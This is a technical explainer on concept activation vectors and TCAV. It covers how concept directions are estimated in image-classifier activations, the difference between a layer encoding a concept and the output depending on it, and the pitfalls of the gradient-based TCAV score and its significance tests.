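# Testing whether a neural network depends on a concept: gradient-based and relevance-based scores for concept activation vectors

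## Concepts as directions, and the difference between encoding a concept and using it

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that stands for a concept people have a word for, such as "striped" or "female". Researchers use CAVs to test whether a trained network's output depends on a concept, even one that nobody labelled in the training data. *TCAV* (Kim, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea for image classifiers, and *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) brought it to a wider audience. There are two main kinds of test. A gradient test measures how the output would change if the concept were slightly stronger. A relevance test divides the network's actual output among its internal parts and measures the concept's share. The two tests can give different results for the same concept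 in the same picture.

### A classifier cut in two

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and returns a score for each class it can recognise, such as zebra, cab or cucumber. A class's logit is its raw score, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The network has layers between the pixels and the logits, and each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Each position in a layer's list is a unit, and the whole list for one input is the layer's activation, written a.

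Choosing a layer l divides the classifier into two parts. The lower part maps the input x to the layer's activation, a = f(x), and the upper part maps that activation to the logit of one class, h(a). Running f and then h gives the same logit as the original network, but the division lets a researcher examine what the layer contains separately from what the later layers do with it.

A layer with m units produces m numbers, so its activation is a point in a space with m axes, called the activation space. With two units, that point could be plotted on graph paper. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, keep a small grid of values for each pattern they detect. Kim and colleagues join these grids into one list, so a layer that detects 512 patterns, each with a 14-by-14 grid, has an activation space of 100,352 dimensions.

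A direction in this space is also a list of m numbers, which give how far to move along each axis. The dot product of an activation and a direction measures how far the activation lies along that direction. We compute it by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the results. For example, with two units, a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and an activation a = (3, 1), the dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

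A linear classifier is a dot product with a threshold. Suppose someone collects photographs of striped things and random things, and records the activation of each at layer l. Training a linear classifier on these activations finds a vector of weights that scores most striped photographs above the threshold and most of the others below it. The points exactly at the threshold form a flat boundary, and the weight vector is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. In the original method, this vector is the CAV for "striped".

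Researchers look for a direction rather than a single "stripe unit" because a concept may not have a unit to itself. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) cites work in which a weighted combination of units represented a concept better than any single unit. The broader assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states it as the view that concepts form linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents) in a model's representations. This remains a hypothesis, and a linear classifier can miss a concept that a layer stores nonlinearly.

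The gradient g is a list of slopes, one per unit. Each slope is the change in the logit divided by a tiny change in that unit's activation, with the other units held fixed. If the upper part of the network were just 4a₁ − a₂, the gradient would be (4, −1) for every picture. In a real network the upper part is nonlinear, so the gradient differs from one picture to the next and reliably predicts the effects of small changes only.

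### What heatmaps left unanswered

When Kim and colleagues began this work, a popular way to explain an image classifier was the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on a logit. If the map highlights a zebra's flank, it doesn't show whether the stripes, the black-and-white colouring or the outline of the body mattered, because all three are in the highlighted area.

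*CRAFT* (2022) argues that heatmaps show "where" a model looks but not "what" it sees there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, for which the heatmap highlights the black eye and the red stripe on the head. The heatmap doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these features determined the prediction, or how much they counted compared with the bird's feathers.

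Some concepts do not correspond to any input feature. The 2017 paper gives the example of a widely used image network that has an output class for "doctor" but no input feature for "man" or "woman", so scoring its inputs, however accurately, cannot measure gender bias. The slides for Kim's conference talk *Interpretability beyond feature attribution* use a photograph that a network labels "cash machine". One can ask whether the person or the glasses in the photograph mattered to that label, and whether the same holds for the other pictures the network labels that way. A heatmap describes only one picture, so it cannot answer the second question. In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to a mismatch in vocabulary, because pixels work well enough for a model but people explain things to each other in larger,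 meaningful units.

Kim and colleagues also tested how well people can tell from heatmaps what a network relies on. They trained networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, so that a network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both. In one training set the caption always named the right class, and in others random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. Accuracy on pictures without captions then gave a rough ground truth, since a network that still did well must have learned from the picture. Fifty online workers looked at heatmaps from two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The test covered only two heatmap methods and three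 classes, so it doesn't show that heatmaps fail in general. But choosing between picture and caption is relatively easy, because they mostly occupy different parts of the image, unlike concepts such as stripes and body shape.

### The proposal of 2017 and 2018

Kim and colleagues let the user define the concept by example. For "striped", the user gathers striped pictures and random pictures, runs both through the lower part of the network, and trains the linear classifier described above. The network itself does not need retraining. Kim and colleagues used 30 to 500 pictures per concept.

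In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) had already trained linear classifiers on activations. They called these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe measures whether a linear classifier can read information about some factor from a layer, without changing the network.

Kim and colleagues added a second step that tests how the concept affects the network's output. In the 2017 version, they added the CAV to a picture's activation, or subtracted it, ran the upper part of the network on the result and recorded whether the probability of "zebra" went up or down. They conceded that adding the vector was "a bit ad-hoc", since its length depends on how the classifier's training turned out. In the 2018 version, they used a derivative instead, and the main measure became the TCAV score,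 the share of a class's pictures for which a slight increase in the concept would raise the class's logit.

### Encoding, sensitivity and contribution

"The network uses stripes to recognise zebras" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

- **Encoding:** someone can read from the activation whether the picture contains stripes.
- **Sensitivity:** the zebra logit would change if the stripes became stronger or weaker.
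- **Contribution:** the stripes account for some part of the zebra logit that this picture received.

A two-unit layer is enough to show the difference between encoding a concept and using it. The first unit measures stripes, from 0 for none to 1 for a fully striped animal. The second is 1 if the background is green and 0 otherwise. The upper part of the network computes the zebra logit as 4 times the first unit plus 0 times the second.

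A zebra on grass has the activation (1, 1) and a logit of 4. The layer encodes the background perfectly, because a linear classifier can identify it without error by checking whether the second unit is above one half. Changing the grass to sand changes the activation to (1, 0) but leaves the logit at 4, so the logit is not sensitive to the background. The background also contributes nothing to the original logit, since all 4 points came through the stripe unit. The layer therefore has an accurate CAV for "green background", even though the background does not affect whether the network classifies the animal as a zebra.

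The same unit could still carry a large weight in the logit for another output, such as "golf course". Sensitivity and contribution are therefore always defined for a particular output, while encoding is a property of the layer alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a representation can also hold information left over from earlier processing that later computation never uses.

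Sensitivity and contribution also differ. A plain brown horse on grass has activation (0, 1) and a zebra logit of 0. Painting stripes on the horse would raise the logit, so the network is sensitive to stripes here, but stripes contribute nothing to the current logit because the horse has none. Gradient tests address sensitivity, while relevance tests, which trace an output backwards through the layers, address contribution. For example, *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports that when a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the concept "spotted" contributed more than half of the dalmatian logit. This helps explain that one error, but it doesn't show how a few more spots would have changed the logit.

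### Encoding without use in trained networks

The background unit is a made-up example, but trained networks behave like it often enough to matter, and even untrained ones do. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a digit-recognition network whose weights were still random. The best probe identified the digit with an error of about 2%, although the network's own output layer was still untrained.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer. A probe still recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy from a network trained on this set, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on sentences of mixed tense. Guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the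 networks started with. In a related experiment with random starting vectors, accuracy for the same type of network fell to about 61%, which is still better than chance.

Removing a concept from the activations tests more directly whether the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They found the directions from which a linear classifier, or probe, could read a grammatical property, deleted them from the activations, and measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could identify with 85% accuracy where phrases begin, yet deleting that information moved word prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. (When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, the same deletion lowered accuracy by a little under one point.) Deleting coarse parts of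 speech, such as noun and verb, cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss in word prediction accuracy.

A single direction can also mix features that the network uses with features that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe that reads truthfulness from a language model and broke the activations down into thousands of smaller features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, as measured by its gradient. Deleting features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number that were only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting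 random features flipped 1%. Alignment with the probe therefore gives some information about whether the model uses a feature, but the gradient adds a good deal.

A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count simple shapes and then transplanted activations between pictures with different counts. In the middle layers, a probe did poorly at reading the total from image patches that contained objects, but transplanting the activations of one such patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting them did not change the answer. The experiment used only one small network and artificial images. Even so, it means that a linear classifier's poor accuracy is weak evidence that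 a layer plays no part in a decision.

This distinction matters when auditing a medical model. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained skin-cancer classifiers with and without a planted shortcut, the circular edge of a microscope lens added to some of the melanoma images. On test images with the lens edge, the early layers of both kinds of network encoded it. The network trained without the shortcut filtered it out a few layers before the output, while the one that had learned the shortcut carried it through to the prediction. Finding an accurate classifier for "microscope" in an early layer would therefore not distinguish the faulty network from the harmless one. Rane and colleagues say CAVs were designed to solve this problem by measuring the output's sensitivity to the concept as well as reading the concept out, but they dispute that the resulting scores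 do so in practice.

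## How a concept activation vector is estimated, and what direction it points in

Gradient tests and relevance tests both take the CAV as given, so any error in the vector affects the score. The vector is an estimate, often based on the activations of a few dozen pictures in a space of a hundred thousand dimensions. The two main ways to compute it are to train a linear classifier and to subtract one average activation from another. The resulting vectors often classify pictures about equally well but can point in different directions. The best direction for detecting a concept generally differs from the direction in which the activation moves when someone adds the concept to a picture.

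### The weights of a linear classifier

Kim and colleagues' original CAV, v, is the weight vector w of a linear classifier, scaled to length 1. The label t is +1 for a concept picture and −1 for a random one. The classifier's output is w·a + b, where the constant b sets the threshold.

The usual classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It minimises the average of max(0, 1 − t(w·a + b)) over the training pictures, plus a penalty on the length of w. A picture adds nothing to this average once it is far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Logistic regression, a common alternative, converts w·a + b into a probability and makes the correct labels as probable as possible. Ridge regression fits w·a + b to the labels by least squares, also with a penalty on the length of w.

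When the activations have far more dimensions than there are training pictures, the data do not determine a single boundary. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic classifiers for 148 kinds of object on activations from ResNet50, a widely used image network. Each classifier was trained on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it, and separated them perfectly. Many other boundaries would also have separated them, so the one a classifier learns depends on the penalty and the training algorithm.

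Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, measured how much the estimated vector varies with the choice of random pictures. They kept the concept pictures fixed, drew a new set of random pictures 30 times, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a late layer of ResNet50, SVM vectors for the same concept had an average similarity of 0.19, or an angle of about 79 degrees, even though the same classifiers identified new pictures with 98% accuracy.

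### The difference of means

The simpler method subtracts the mean activation for the other pictures, μ₋, from the mean activation for the concept pictures, μ₊, and scales the difference to length 1. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, credit this estimator to a 2019 dissertation by Martin.

FastCAV is a slight variant that subtracts the average of all the pictures, with and without the concept, but gives the same direction. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed in *Concept Activation Vectors* that the FastCAV vector is μ₊ − μ₋ multiplied by n₋/(n₊ + n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of pictures with and without the concept. The factor is one half for sets of equal size, and scaling the vector to length 1 removes it.

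Averaging is attractive because it is fast. It takes one pass over the activations, while an SVM trained by gradient descent needs many. Schmalwasser and colleagues report 0.3 seconds per vector for the late ResNet50 layer, against 13.8 for the SVM. The times were 6.1 and 252 seconds for a larger model with about a million dimensions in the layer. The average speed-up was 46-fold. Wenkmann and Garreau repeat this figure as an advantage over logistic regression, but the comparison was with an SVM. The time saved matters because users typically compute dozens of vectors per concept to check that a result is not due to chance.

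FastCAV loses little accuracy on average compared with the SVM. It classified new pictures better in 43.6% of cases, the SVM did better in 36.9%, and they tied in the rest. But FastCAV can be much less accurate, as in one layer of a vision transformer where it reached 55% and the SVM 95%. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that it fails when the two averages are close together compared with the spread of the pictures around them.

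FastCAV vectors also changed less from one set of random pictures to the next. In one ResNet50 layer, their average similarity was 0.82, compared with 0.19 for the SVM vectors. This is partly because the test used the same concept pictures each time, which kept μ₊ fixed. Vectors can be similar across sets and still point in the wrong direction.

### Reading a concept and adding it

Consider a layer with two units. Let s be the strength of the concept, say stripes, and let d be a distractor, something unrelated to the concept, say the brightness of the picture. The first unit responds to both s and d, and the second responds only to d, so the activation is a = (s + d, d).

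Subtracting the second unit from the first recovers the stripes exactly, since (s + d) − d = s. This is the dot product of the activation with (1, −1), which is the filter direction. If s rises by 1 and the brightness d stays the same, the activation goes from (s + d, d) to (s + 1 + d, d), a change of (1, 0). This is the pattern direction, and it lies 45 degrees from the filter direction. The second unit holds no information about stripes, but its weight in the filter is as large in magnitude as the first unit's because subtracting it cancels the brightness.

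Each direction is a poor substitute for the other. For example, a striped picture with s = 1 and d = 2 has activation (3, 2), and a plain but brighter one with s = 0 and d = 5 has activation (5, 5). The filter scores them 1 and 0, which are the correct values of s. The pattern scores them 3 and 5, so it ranks the plain picture as more striped.

The filter is the wrong direction for changing the concept. Adding (1, −1) to the striped picture's activation gives (4, 1), which corresponds to s = 3 and d = 1, so the step adds stripes but also darkens the picture. A gradient test along a filter direction therefore mixes the effect of the concept with that of the distractor, which can reverse the sign of the score.

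The distinction comes from *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014), which drew it for classifiers of brain recordings. The weights of these classifiers reflect noise and unrelated activity as well as the signal of interest. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applied the argument to CAVs and proposed the pattern-CAV as a remedy.

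Their method turns the regression round. A classifier predicts the label from the activation, while a pattern-CAV predicts the activation from the label, one unit at a time. The solution is

v ∝ cov(a, t) / var(t),

where cov(a, t) lists the covariance of each unit with the label. Suppose the labels are 1 and 0 and a share p of the pictures contain the concept. Then the covariance is p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), which leaves μ₊ − μ₋. The pattern-CAV is the difference of means again. In the two-unit example, if striped and plain pictures are equally bright on average, it gives (1, 0), as it should.

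An older classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, shows how the two directions are related. Its weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each set, a table of how the units vary together. The filter is therefore the pattern after a correction for shared variation. If every unit varies equally and independently of the others, the correction changes nothing, and Schmalwasser and colleagues show that FastCAV then coincides with Fisher's discriminant. In the example, give brightness a variance of 1 and add a little independent noise, with variance 0.25, to each unit. The formula then gives weights proportional to (1.25, −1), close to the ideal filter. If brightness never varied, it would give (1, 0).

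The penalty on long weight vectors also helps determine whether a classifier's CAV is closer to a filter or to a pattern. Schnoor and colleagues show that as the penalty in ridge regression grows, the weights approach the difference of means.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the pattern for testing sensitivity and for removing a concept from a network, but say that a filter may be better for deciding whether a picture contains the concept. Doumanoglou and colleagues use an unsupervised method to look for both at once, as pairs of directions with one for reading a concept and one for writing it.

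### Evidence for the pattern direction

Pahde and colleagues first compared the methods on simulated two-dimensional activations, where the concept lay along the horizontal axis. When they added noise along a slanted line, the classifier's weights tilted away from the axis, which cancelled more of the noise, while the difference of means stayed on the axis. They proved that this tilt improves the classifier's expected fit. For noise at 45 degrees and little other noise, their formula gives (1, −1), the filter in the example above.

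In another simulation, they stretched the concept's axis by a factor of 1,000. The weight that logistic regression puts on that axis shrinks by the same factor, because a smaller weight produces the same output. The difference of means grows with the axis. In the main text, they call the pattern-CAV "invariant under feature scaling", but the derivation in their appendix shows that it scales in proportion, as a direction of movement should.

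Testing the methods on real networks requires a known concept direction, so Pahde and colleagues added concepts to the images themselves. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. They then ran the same image through the network with and without the concept and used the difference between the two activations as the true direction.

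In VGG16, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were at all 13 convolutional layers and for all three datasets, although the SVM separated the pictures better. The benchmark somewhat favours the difference of means, because averaging many "with minus without" differences is nearly the same calculation. But the benchmark is still relevant, because a pattern direction is meant to represent the change from "without" to "with".

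They also retrained the networks to ignore the timestamp by adding a penalty for sensitivity along the CAV. In VGG16, the share of relevance falling on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the pattern-CAV, but only to 55% with the SVM's CAV. The other two networks benefited less. In ResNet18, the share barely changed with any CAV, from 30% to 28% at best. The pattern-CAV raised ResNet18's accuracy on images that all carried a timestamp from 54% to 73%, compared with 59% for the SVM's CAV, but accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 76%.

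### Concepts that come with company

Now suppose that brightness, the distractor, is correlated with the concept, so that the striped pictures are brighter than the plain ones by 1 on average. The difference of means becomes (2, 1), which points partly towards brightness, because averaging removes a distractor only if it is equally common in both sets. The filter (1, −1) still recovers the stripes exactly.

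A classifier can in principle cancel a feature that merely accompanies the concept, as the filter does here. In practice, it has too few training pictures to distinguish such a feature from those that belong to the concept, and the accompanying feature may separate the pictures just as well.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how well a classifier can detect a concept from accompanying features alone. They trained an ordinary classifier to detect, for example, horses, and ran it on pictures without horses until it had wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse". Then they trained a second classifier to separate these false alarms from ordinary pictures, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. Averaged over all 148 concepts, the classifiers trained on false alarms were 74% accurate at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it, compared with 81% for the ordinary classifiers.

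The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Part of the 0.62 similarity comes from the procedure, because the first classifier selected the pictures used to train the second. The figure does not mean that 62% of an ordinary CAV is spurious. The accuracy result is still a reason for caution, because it shows that a vector can classify a concept well without being fitted to any examples of it.

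They also replaced the background of each test picture with a random one. The table gives the average accuracy before and after this change, where guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the share of the evidence for the concept that came from inside the object's outline. The third method trains the vector to respond where the object appears in the picture, which requires someone to have drawn the object's outline.

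| Method | Original pictures | Random backgrounds | Evidence from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14% |
| Training on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23% |

Some of the drop may occur because the network has difficulty with odd pictures, such as an object pasted onto an unrelated scene. But the images that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated to show what each vector responds to are consistent with the table. The classifier's CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the one for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because they can show open sky.

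More training pictures improved the classifiers but not the difference of means. If 99 of 100 car pictures show a road, the one without a road hardly changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit it.

Two concepts can also share a direction because they occur together in the data. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*, where they studied it using generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colours and shapes combined freely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated. When triangles were the only red shapes, the two vectors became somewhat similar. When red and triangle occurred only together, the vectors were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

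Because of this, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangle" in the dataset where only triangles could be red, although colour was not part of the class's definition. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it was probably not relying on colour. They also found that CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts tend to point in opposing directions, so a vector for "red" partly means "not blue" and "not green".

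### The pictures without the concept

Researchers choose the concept pictures carefully and often draw the non-concept pictures at random, but both sets have equal weight in the formula μ₊ − μ₋. If using different non-concept pictures shifts μ₋, the unscaled CAV shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of comparison images affected the CAVs for a network that detects melanoma. With random skin images, the classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" were poor, with accuracies of 50% to 65%. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%, but the resulting vectors were hard to interpret. The CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a zero or negative similarity to every other concept except its opposite, "irregular vascular structures". This pattern disappeared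 with random images.

They suspect that the shared comparison set is responsible. The formula makes this plausible, because subtracting the same "absent" average from both concepts leaves two vectors that each point partly towards having any visible vessels at all. A CAV describes a contrast between two sets of pictures, although it is named after only one of them.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the worst case by searching for a vector that would push a small image classifier's concept sensitivities for three classes towards signs chosen in advance. The distributions of the scores shifted accordingly. The researchers present this as an attack that exploits the freedom in choosing non-concept data. The attack shows that someone could manipulate the scores, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary change of random pictures would affect them.

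Wenkmann and Garreau proved, under mild conditions, that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples and the concept examples stay fixed. They measure variance by computing the vector many times with fresh random examples and adding up the variances of its entries. Their experiments showed the same pattern for logistic regression, SVMs and the difference of means, on images, text, tables of personal data and models that combine images with text. The difference of means gave the least variable vectors for a given amount of computing time.

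A formula from Schnoor and colleagues shows what extra random pictures cannot fix. The covariance of the difference of means is

Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋,

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe the spread of activations in the two sets. More random pictures shrink only the second term. The first depends on the number of concept pictures, which are usually scarce; Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60. And even an unlimited supply of both kinds would only make the vector settle down. It would not remove a companion such as the road from the CAV for "car".

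A more stable vector doesn't guarantee a more stable TCAV score. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score levelled off while the variance of the vector kept falling. The score depends only on whether each picture's sensitivity is positive, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign after a tiny change in the vector. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting a fixed number of random examples into one large set to get a stable vector, but dividing them into several moderate sets and averaging the scores to get a stable score.

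### Position and layer

In a convolutional network, the usual CAV has a separate weight for every position in each pattern's grid. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the vector will have large weights mainly on the left and will represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues produced such vectors deliberately, to test whether a network treats a concept differently depending on where it appears. They can also arise by accident, as in the melanoma study, where the CAV for "dark borders" had its largest weights along the top edge of the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest using one weight per pattern at every position. For classifiers, this slightly raised accuracy on both the original and the altered pictures, but it would be unsuitable for a concept that depends on position.

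Each layer also needs its own CAV, and vectors with the same name need not mean the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues give a strict test for whether two of them match. Let f stand for the computation between an earlier layer and a later one, and let v₁ and v₂ be the CAVs at those layers. They are consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input, so that adding the concept early has the same effect as adding it late. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats itself exactly with every step of v₁. A trained network is unlikely to have that form. In ResNet50, even when they searched directly for the best-matching v₂, an error remained.

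The mismatch also affects TCAV scores. Classifiers for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer of ResNet50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested. But the TCAV scores showed a positive sensitivity to stripes for "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer, and no such sensitivity in earlier layers. Across all combinations of 16 concepts and six classes, layers completely disagreed about the direction of an effect in only 2.1% of cases, but disagreed substantially in 14%.

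For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers, though this may expose a conflict without resolving it. In the melanoma network, results at one layer indicated that a ruler in the image made a melanoma diagnosis more likely, while results at a later layer indicated the opposite. The accuracies of the classifiers at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one layer over the other.

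## The gradient test: directional derivatives and the TCAV score

The gradient test starts from a picture's activation a and a CAV v of length 1. It measures how fast a class's logit changes as the activation moves from a in the direction of v. Kim and colleagues define this concept sensitivity as a limit:

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε.

Nobody has to take the step in practice. Moving the activation by εv changes unit i by εvᵢ, and the slope gᵢ turns this into a change of εvᵢgᵢ in the logit. Adding up the units gives ε(v·g), and dividing by ε leaves

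S = v·g.

Suppose the upper part of a network multiplies the activations of two units, so h(a) = a₁a₂, and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8). A picture with activation (3, 1) has a logit of 3 and a gradient of (1, 3), so its sensitivity is S = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. A step of length 0.01 along the CAV raises the logit by about 0.03, which is 0.01 × S. A step of length 1 raises it by 3.48 rather than 3, because the gradient changes along the way. A second picture with activation (1, 3) has the same logit, but its gradient is (3, 1) and its sensitivity is 2.6.

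The gradient doesn't depend on the concept, so one backward pass per picture is enough for any number of CAVs at the same layer. S is measured in logit points per unit of distance in the activation space. A distance of 1 can be large in one layer and negligible in another, so the size of S is hard to compare between layers.

### Counting positive sensitivities

S is calculated for one picture, and the TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which S is above zero. The score ranges from 0, when slightly more of the concept would raise the logit for none of the class's pictures, to 1, when it would raise the logit for all of them. Kim and colleagues chose this measure because it is easy to interpret, and noted that others could account for the size of S.

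The table shows how much the count leaves out. It uses invented sensitivities of the zebra logit for five zebra pictures and two concepts.

| Concept | Sensitivities for the five pictures | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, −6.0 | 0.8 | −1.06 |
| Grass | 5.0, 4.0, 6.0, −0.1, −0.2 | 0.6 | 2.94 |

"Striped" has the higher TCAV score, although four of its five effects are tiny and the fifth is large and negative. If the two small negative effects for "grass" were each 0.3 higher, its score would rise from 0.6 to 1.0, but its mean would rise only from 2.94 to 3.06.

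The count also treats a sensitivity of exactly zero as if it were negative. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for stripes and one for a green background, the gradient of the zebra logit was (4, 0). The ideal CAV for "green background" is (0, 1), so S is 0 for every picture and the TCAV score is 0, the same as for a concept that counts against zebras. If estimation error tilts the CAV slightly, to about (0.01, 1), S becomes 0.04 for every picture and the score becomes 1, even though the logit does not depend on the background. A tilt the other way returns the score to 0.

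Some software reports magnitude alongside the count. A tutorial for Captum, a library of tools for explaining neural networks, tests "striped" on 50 zebra pictures in the image network GoogLeNet. The tutorial averages gradients over several points instead of using only the gradient at the picture, so its values are not exactly S. At one layer, replacing one set of random pictures with another left the count at 1.00 but reduced the magnitude from 2.20 to 1.08.

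### Repeating the test with new random pictures

Any two sets of pictures can be used to train a CAV, even if the pictures within each set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They reason that a meaningful concept should give consistent TCAV scores.

They check for consistency with a two-sided t-test. The null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find, is that the average score is 0.5. The test statistic is

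t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √n),

where n is the number of runs. "Two-sided" means that scores well below 0.5 count as well as scores well above it. A large t, in either direction, corresponds to a small p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true.

For example, suppose 10 runs have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Then t is 2.5 and the p-value is about 0.03. With the same mean and standard deviation over 500 runs, t is 18. Even a mean of 0.52 would give a t of 3 over 500 runs, and a p-value of about 0.003. The researcher chooses the number of runs, so a small p-value can come from a very small departure from 0.5 and does not measure how much the concept matters.

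Testing many concepts, classes and layers also lets some results pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the p-value threshold by the number of tests. Kim and colleagues divided 0.05 by 2, which gives 0.025, but one of their charts alone shows 30 scores, for three textures at ten points in GoogLeNet. If none of those textures mattered, 0.75 scores would still pass on average at 0.025. Correcting for all 30 would lower the threshold to about 0.0017.

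The test removed at least one misleading result. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

### Random concepts or 0.5

A researcher can compare a TCAV score with the scores of random "concepts" instead of with 0.5. To get a random concept's score, the researcher takes two sets of random pictures, treats one as the concept, and computes the TCAV score as usual. Repeating this with new sets gives a null distribution, which shows how meaningless concepts score in the same network.

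Random concepts score 0.5 on average, because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV and the sign of every S, which turns a score of 0.9 into an equally likely score of 0.1. But if the gradients of all the zebra pictures point in similar directions, almost any vector will have a positive dot product with nearly all of them or with nearly none, so most random concepts will score close to 0 or 1.

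Repeating the test with new random pictures does not reveal this. Suppose someone draws 50 random pictures, labels them "concept X" and keeps them fixed while drawing 500 comparison sets. By chance, the 50 pictures contain slightly more striped objects than usual. This biases all 500 CAVs in the same way, because the average activation of the concept pictures is the same each time. The scores may then fall consistently on one side of 0.5 and pass the t-test, even though concept X means nothing.

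Random concepts are therefore the stricter comparison, as long as the researcher compares the score with the full distribution of their scores, not just the average. Suppose "striped" scores 0.9, and 12 of 100 random concepts score at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. Counting the observed score as one more draw gives a p-value of (12 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.13. This is weak evidence, even if a t-test on 500 runs for "striped" shows that its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

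This comparison is easy to set up incorrectly. Captum's tutorial pairs "striped" with each of four random sets and runs a t-test between the scores of "striped" and the scores of the random sets in the same pairs. But the random set's CAV in each pair is the "striped" CAV reversed, so the two scores add up to 1. In one pair they are 0.98 and 0.02. The test is therefore the same as comparing the "striped" scores with 0.5, except that t comes out about 41% too large (a factor of √2) because the test treats the two scores in each pair as independent. The correct comparison is between the "striped" scores and the scores for pairs of random sets, which the tutorial also computes.

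### Untrained networks

Comparing "striped" with random concepts tests whether it differs from an arbitrary set of pictures, but not whether the result depends on anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods fail the second test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" brain activity when they used the standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons.

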